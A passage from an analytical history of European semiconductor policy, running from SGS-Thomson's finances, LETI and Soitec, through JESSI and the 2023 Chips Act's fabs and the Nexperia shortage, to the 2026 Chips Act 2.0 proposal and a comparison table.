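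Pistorio's explanation may reconcile the two accounts. He told Tech Monitor around 1993 that operating results had been quite good over the previous five years but had not covered all the other costs. The company had spent about $350 million on the merger and had started with $671 million in debt. At 10% interest, that debt alone would have cost $67 million a year. Venegoni may therefore have been reporting either a profit before some of these charges or a short-lived one.

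### Did persistence pay off?

In 1998 Randet argued that French electronics had succeeded through decades of persistence. He wrote that new technology often takes ten years to get from a first demonstration to production, and that France had never stopped treating chips as strategic. As LETI's director, Randet had an interest in this conclusion. Defence money had long supported LETI's research, and he was arguing that the state should replace that money as military budgets fell. A European Commission merger decision shows that LETI's parent, the CEA, had also become a part-owner of SGS-Thomson, with its industrial arm taking joint control alongside France Télécom and the Italian state holding company Finmeccanica.

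The history of STMicroelectronics, as SGS-Thomson was renamed in 1998, gives his view some support. EFCIS's managers took over most of Thomson's chip business in 1981 and 1982, and Joseph Borel, one of LETI's early MOS researchers, became its technical director. Without the EFCIS staff, Thomson would have had much less MOS expertise to bring to the merger. Several of them later worked at STMicroelectronics's large research and production site at Crolles, near Grenoble. The CEA (2017) also presents EFCIS as the origin of STMicroelectronics, although it gets the founding date wrong by five years.

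After twenty years of persistence, France had a company that ranked eighteenth in the world and was losing money. Its position improved after it gained an Italian partner, a new chief executive and a larger product range. These changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. France had also persisted with its national computer maker, at greater expense, without comparable success.

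Randet conceded that a growing market had helped. He said it had grown by an average of 17% a year since 1965, a rate that would multiply sales about 150 times by 1997. SGS-Thomson doubled its sales in the five years after the merger, growing about 15% a year, but rose only from fifteenth to thirteenth place by Pistorio's count. Market growth could account for most of that sales growth, but it does not explain the company's later rise to fifth in 2005, with revenue of $8.9 billion, in the iSuppli ranking reproduced in *Semiconductor sales leaders by year*.

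Public money also kept the company alive long enough to get there. Tech Monitor reported that France and Italy agreed in the early 1990s to provide just over $2 billion over five years. France's half was about eight times the budget of the 1977 plan in dollars, before adjusting for inflation. A Sénat report described an earlier rescue plan, which would have combined the CEA's industrial business with Thomson's civil electronics, as an admission of failure by the state as a shareholder. The state was persistent here too, but in covering losses and debts rather than in the patient research that Randet was defending.

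Soitec is a better example of what he meant. It makes wafers with a thin layer of silicon on an insulator. The CEA and the defence procurement agency began a programme in 1982 to develop radiation-resistant chips. This kind of wafer turned out to reduce power consumption too, which made it useful in portable electronics. EFCIS had considered a related material, silicon on sapphire, for its standard chips in the late 1970s but rejected it because of its cost and quality. According to Randet, Soitec was the world's largest manufacturer of silicon-on-insulator wafers by 1998.

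LETI's path from research to Soitec can be explained without a merger or foreign partner, and the sixteen years it took fit his argument about time. But Soitec supplied wafers to chip makers and did not compete with them. Its success is good evidence for long-term funding of a laboratory like LETI, but it does little to justify the subsidies for Sescosem or Eurotechnique.

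## European chip programmes from JESSI to the Chips Acts

In 1989 SGS-Thomson, two years old and still deep in debt, joined Philips and Siemens in JESSI, the Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative. Each new generation of chip technology cost more than the last, and most national champions could no longer pay for it alone. The European Union took up the problem again with the Chips Act of 2023, and in June 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement.

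### JESSI

JESSI was meant to bring European chip makers level with their Japanese and American rivals by the mid-1990s. The partners planned to spend about 3.8 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro) over eight years. Companies would pay half, and national governments and the European Community would pay the rest.

The companies kept their own technology and divided up the memory chips. Siemens took dynamic memory, the main memory of computers. Philips took static memory, which is faster but needs more space, and SGS-Thomson took chips that keep their data without power. The division soon broke down. Philips, in serious financial trouble, dropped static memory in 1990. In the same year Siemens, which ran Europe's most ambitious memory project, agreed to develop its next dynamic memory with the American company IBM.

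JESSI also had to deal with foreign ownership, the issue France had argued over with Bull. After Fujitsu of Japan bought control of the British computer maker ICL in 1990, JESSI's board removed ICL from some of its projects. But foreign ownership did not always exclude a company, since the board let IBM's European business take part in other projects.

JESSI's members had better customers than Sescosem had. Philips and Thomson made televisions, and Siemens made telephone exchanges. In the 1990s GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones, helped Nokia and Ericsson become large buyers of chips.

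European companies accounted for 8% of the world's capital spending on semiconductors in 1990, 9% in 1995 and 11% in 2000, but only 4% in 2010, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). JESSI may have contributed to the rise before 2000, though the mobile phone boom could explain it equally well.

Siemens's chip business became Infineon, which spun off its memory division as Qimonda. When Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009, Europe lost memory chips, JESSI's largest bet. Infineon, STMicroelectronics and NXP, the successor to Philips's chip business, are still the largest European chip makers, but none of them makes the most advanced processors.

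### The 2023 Chips Act

In 2013 the Commission adopted a strategy to reverse the decline in Europe's share of world chip production. European capacity grew by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but Europe's share kept falling because capacity elsewhere grew faster. The Commission drafted the Chips Act in a hurry during the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic, and the auditors criticised it for not first fully examining why the 2013 strategy had failed.

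The Act supported research and pilot production, made it easier for governments to subsidise new factories, and set up a system for responding to shortages. The Commission measured the Act's success against an existing target that the EU would make 20% of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips by value by 2030. It presented this as a doubling of the EU's share. Because the world market was growing, that meant roughly quadrupling Europe's production capacity.

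Chip makers name each generation of technology by a length in nanometres (nm), or millionths of a millimetre. The number no longer measures any part of a transistor, but a smaller number means a newer and denser chip. The Commission defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5 nm. Its starting figure of 10%, however, came from the revenues of companies headquartered in the EU, including firms that sell designs or factory equipment. In 2020 only two companies in the world made chips even at 5 nm, one in Taiwan and one in South Korea, so Europe had no cutting-edge production.

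The same confusion affects the forecasts. The European Court of Auditors' *Key facts and findings* (2025) put the EU's share at 9.8% in 2022 and forecast 11.7% for 2030. heise online's *European chip production* objected that the forecast dated from summer 2024, before Intel suspended its German project indefinitely. But the forecast came from the market researcher IDC, whose study apparently counted only the revenues of EU-based companies. Because Intel is American, its German project would have brought that share little closer to 20% even if it had fully succeeded.

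The planned investment was also small for the target. The Commission announced at least €43 billion of "policy-driven" investment and expected about as much again from private companies. The EU would manage only about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion total, and most of the rest depended on national governments and companies. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, had estimated that Europe needed $264 billion to reach the 20% target and $66 billion to stay at 8%. ASML gains when companies build factories, so it had a reason to estimate high, but even half of its $264 billion figure would have exceeded the Act's total.

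By the time of the audit, the Commission had approved €10.2 billion of national aid for four new fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers or, in some cases, the wafers themselves. About half was for Dresden, and STMicroelectronics was involved in the other three projects. The fate of the best-known fabs varied:

- **Magdeburg:** Intel planned two fabs for the most advanced chips at a cost of more than €30 billion, and Germany promised almost €10 billion in aid. Intel postponed the project in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had invested too much, too early, without enough demand.
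- **Dresden:** TSMC of Taiwan, the largest company making chips to other firms' designs, owns 70% of the joint venture. Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. Germany agreed to pay about €5 billion, half of the cost. Construction began in August 2024, with production planned for late 2027. The fab is designed for 28 to 12 nm chips, mainly for cars and industry.
- **Crolles:** STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer, announced a €7.5 billion fab in 2022, with about €2.9 billion in French aid. It was to use silicon-on-insulator wafers of the kind that Soitec makes. STMicroelectronics expanded its own production there, but by 2025 the joint project had stalled.

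Germany never paid the Magdeburg aid, so the cancellation cost taxpayers little. But it removed apparently the only two cutting-edge fabs among the 13 approved or planned projects that the auditors counted. The Dresden project had less advanced technology, but it also had three shareholders that needed its chips, which may help explain why it went ahead. However, Intel's heavy losses would have endangered Magdeburg in any case.

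GLOBSEC US Foundation's *The Fab is Not Enough* (2026) criticises the Act for subsidising foreign firms while Europe lacks control of the industry's most valuable parts. This criticism applies to Dresden, since TSMC owns the manufacturing technology, but less to the STMicroelectronics projects. Foreign ownership can also bring technology that no European company has. Intel reports that its factory at Leixlip in Ireland mass-produces its Intel 4 and Intel 3 generations and was making 14 nm chips in 2014. The auditors were therefore probably wrong that the EU could make nothing below 22 nm in 2020.

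Ireland thus gives the EU advanced chip production under American control, much as the Texas Instruments factory near Nice did for France in the 1960s. Leixlip is closer to European customers than Taiwan is, but an American company decides what to make in Leixlip and when to invest.

### Nexperia and the supply of ordinary chips

In autumn 2025 European carmakers ran short of basic parts from Nexperia, a Dutch company descended from Philips's chip business. These were transistors, diodes and simple logic chips, many of which sell for a few cents, and the 5 nm target did not cover them. Sesco and Cosem had made the same kinds of parts in the 1960s. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, owned Nexperia.

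On 30 September the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to give itself a veto over important decisions at Nexperia, because it feared that the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan. Carmakers warned that they might have to stop production, and Honda cut output in North America. China began to allow some exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order, but the European and Chinese parts of the company remained in conflict.

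Nexperia already processed most of its wafers in Europe, at Hamburg and Manchester. It then sent about 70% of its products to China for packaging, which involves cutting up the wafers and enclosing and testing the chips. Another European wafer fab, however advanced, would not have solved this problem. Carmakers needed packaging capacity outside China, larger stocks, or a second supplier whose parts they had already tested and approved.

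In the pandemic shortage, too, Europe's main problem was not a lack of cutting-edge chips, the European Court of Auditors found. In a 2022 survey of 43 companies, expected demand was concentrated on chips of 65–90 nm, a much older technology. The survey was small and covered demand only up to 2024, so it is a poor guide to what European companies will need for artificial intelligence.

Making leading-edge chips at home and keeping ordinary chips available are therefore different aims, and a target based on market value favours the first. A part that costs a few cents hardly affects Europe's market share, but a car factory may have to stop without it.

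There are still good arguments for producing advanced chips in Europe. A blockade of Taiwan could cut Europe off from the processors it needs for data centres and defence, and by then it would be too late to build a fab in time. Some in industry also hope that advanced production would give Europe more bargaining power. Orgalim's *Chips Act 2 From Crisis to Strategic Vision*, a position paper from a European industry association, calls for Europe to make itself indispensable to world markets so that other countries will hesitate to coerce it. But Europe might gain this leverage more cheaply by extending its lead in equipment, where ASML is already hard to replace, than by building a fab to compete with TSMC.

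### The 2026 proposal

The Commission presented the Chips Act 2.0, its replacement for the 2023 Act, on 3 June 2026. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes the 2023 Act as mainly supply-driven and puts more emphasis on demand. According to the Commission's evaluation, European industries buy chips in small, fragmented volumes, so new factories could stand partly idle. Sescosem had faced the same difficulty with CII.

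Public buyers could consider security of supply as well as price when they order equipment containing chips for critical infrastructure, and government bodies could place early orders for new European technology. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* explains that "demand accelerators" would match the needs of industry with new chip projects.

This fills a gap in Plan Calcul, which had no such provision for chips. But a supplier with factories in several friendly countries might also meet the criterion, since security of supply does not require European origin. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews its impact assessments, rejected the first version in January 2026. It accepted a revised version in March but complained that the plan to encourage "trusted chips" was still too vague for its effect to be assessed.

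#### Support for chip designers

European companies earn less than 1% of the world's chip design revenue, according to the European Commission's *€525 million investment set to drive new generation of European chip design*. On 4 November 2026 the Commission launched the European Chip Design Platform to help them. The platform offers young companies design software, technical support, ready-made circuit blocks and access to manufacturing, all of which are expensive for a firm without sales.

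The platform is part of the 2023 Act, and the Commission originally expected it to start by the end of 2025. The Commission expects it to "mobilise" €525 million, some of which may be private money. The auditors had earlier listed €400 million of planned EU funding for the platform, so most of the €525 million may be public.

The Commission argues that new European fabs need European designers as customers, but those designers may prefer to have their chips made in Taiwan. The platform could therefore create European chip companies without filling European fabs. The European Court of Auditors found a similar outcome when it examined two EU-funded research projects that developed equipment for cutting-edge chips and reported that the equipment's main users were manufacturers outside the EU.

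#### AI chips and the proposed fabs

The Commission wants Europe to design and make its own AI chips, for which it depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) set out several possible "strategic projects":

| Project | Estimated public and private investment |
|---|---|
| A leading-edge fab, for AI chips among others | €20–40 billion |
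| A memory fab | €15–30 billion |
| Design of leading-edge chips | €8–12 billion |

The leading-edge fab would also package several small chips together to work as one. Pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. Another project would develop prototypes of AI chips and complete computer systems and compare their performance at a common test site. The Commission hopes that new data centres, which it plans to encourage through a separate law, will buy the resulting products.

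It is uncertain whether they would. Companies and other groups that the Commission consulted said cloud and AI companies had weak demand for European AI chips. Amandine Reix, a senior official at France's Directorate General for Enterprise, welcomed the proposal's attention to demand but said of the advanced fab at a conference hosted by LETI, "We want to see that there is really demand in Europe," according to Science|Business.

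Staying out of AI chips can also reduce Europe's share of the world market. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) cites a forecast that the world chip market will grow by 90% in 2026, to $1.51 trillion, largely because of AI. If European sales grew by 20% in such a year, a 10% market share would drop to 6.3%. European companies could sell more chips for cars and industry and still move further from the 20% target. The growth also moves the leading AI chip makers further along the learning curve.

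The memory fab would restore a capability Europe had under JESSI and later lost. Memory makers switched production to AI chips in 2026, leaving European industries short of ordinary memory, so the project is more closely tied to present shortages than the leading-edge fab is. But memory is a standard product with volatile prices, and a new European maker would have to survive the kind of downturn that ruined Qimonda.

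The annexes also cover weaknesses like the one Nexperia exposed. Possible projects include a packaging and testing plant that would mainly serve European industry. The Commission gives no cost for the plant, which would probably need far less money than either of the large fabs.

Faster permits are a cheaper measure. The Commission estimates that permitting and design take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing places. If each year of delay adds 5% to the cost of a project, the extra time adds about 3.1%, or €625 million for a €20 billion fab. Avoiding that delay would save a useful amount but would not make up for a lack of customers.

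#### Where the proposal stands

The proposal includes about €70 million for a platform for companies to share supply-chain information, but the Commission can request the main funding only later, under the EU's 2028–2034 budget. On 5 November the European Semiconductor Industry Association asked in its *Multiannual Financial Framework 2028-2034* (2026) for a protected share of that budget.

The proposal has gone to the European Parliament's industry committee, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026). BILL's automated legislation tracker, *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), still listed it at first reading on 19 November. The 2023 Act therefore remained in force at the start of December 2026, and Parliament and the national governments could still change its proposed replacement.

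### The four programmes compared

| | Components plan, 1967–1975 | JESSI, from 1989 | Chips Act, 2023 | Proposal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | French chips for French computers | Match Japanese and American technology | 20% of world production by 2030 | Less dependence and more demand for European chips |
| **Public money** | About 20 million francs a year for Sescosem | Half of a planned 3.8 billion ECU | Most of the €43 billion announced, largely from national governments | Mostly undecided |
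| **Owner of the technology** | Sescosem, with some American designs | European companies, with IBM as a partner in memory | TSMC in Dresden, STMicroelectronics and its partners in Crolles | Undecided for the leading-edge fab |
| **Expected buyers** | Mainly CII | Makers of televisions and telephone equipment | Left mainly to the companies | Public bodies, data centres and industry |
| **Result** | Sescosem remained weak | Three companies survived, but Europe later lost memory production | Magdeburg cancelled, Dresden under construction, Crolles partly stalled | Still at first reading in November 2026 |
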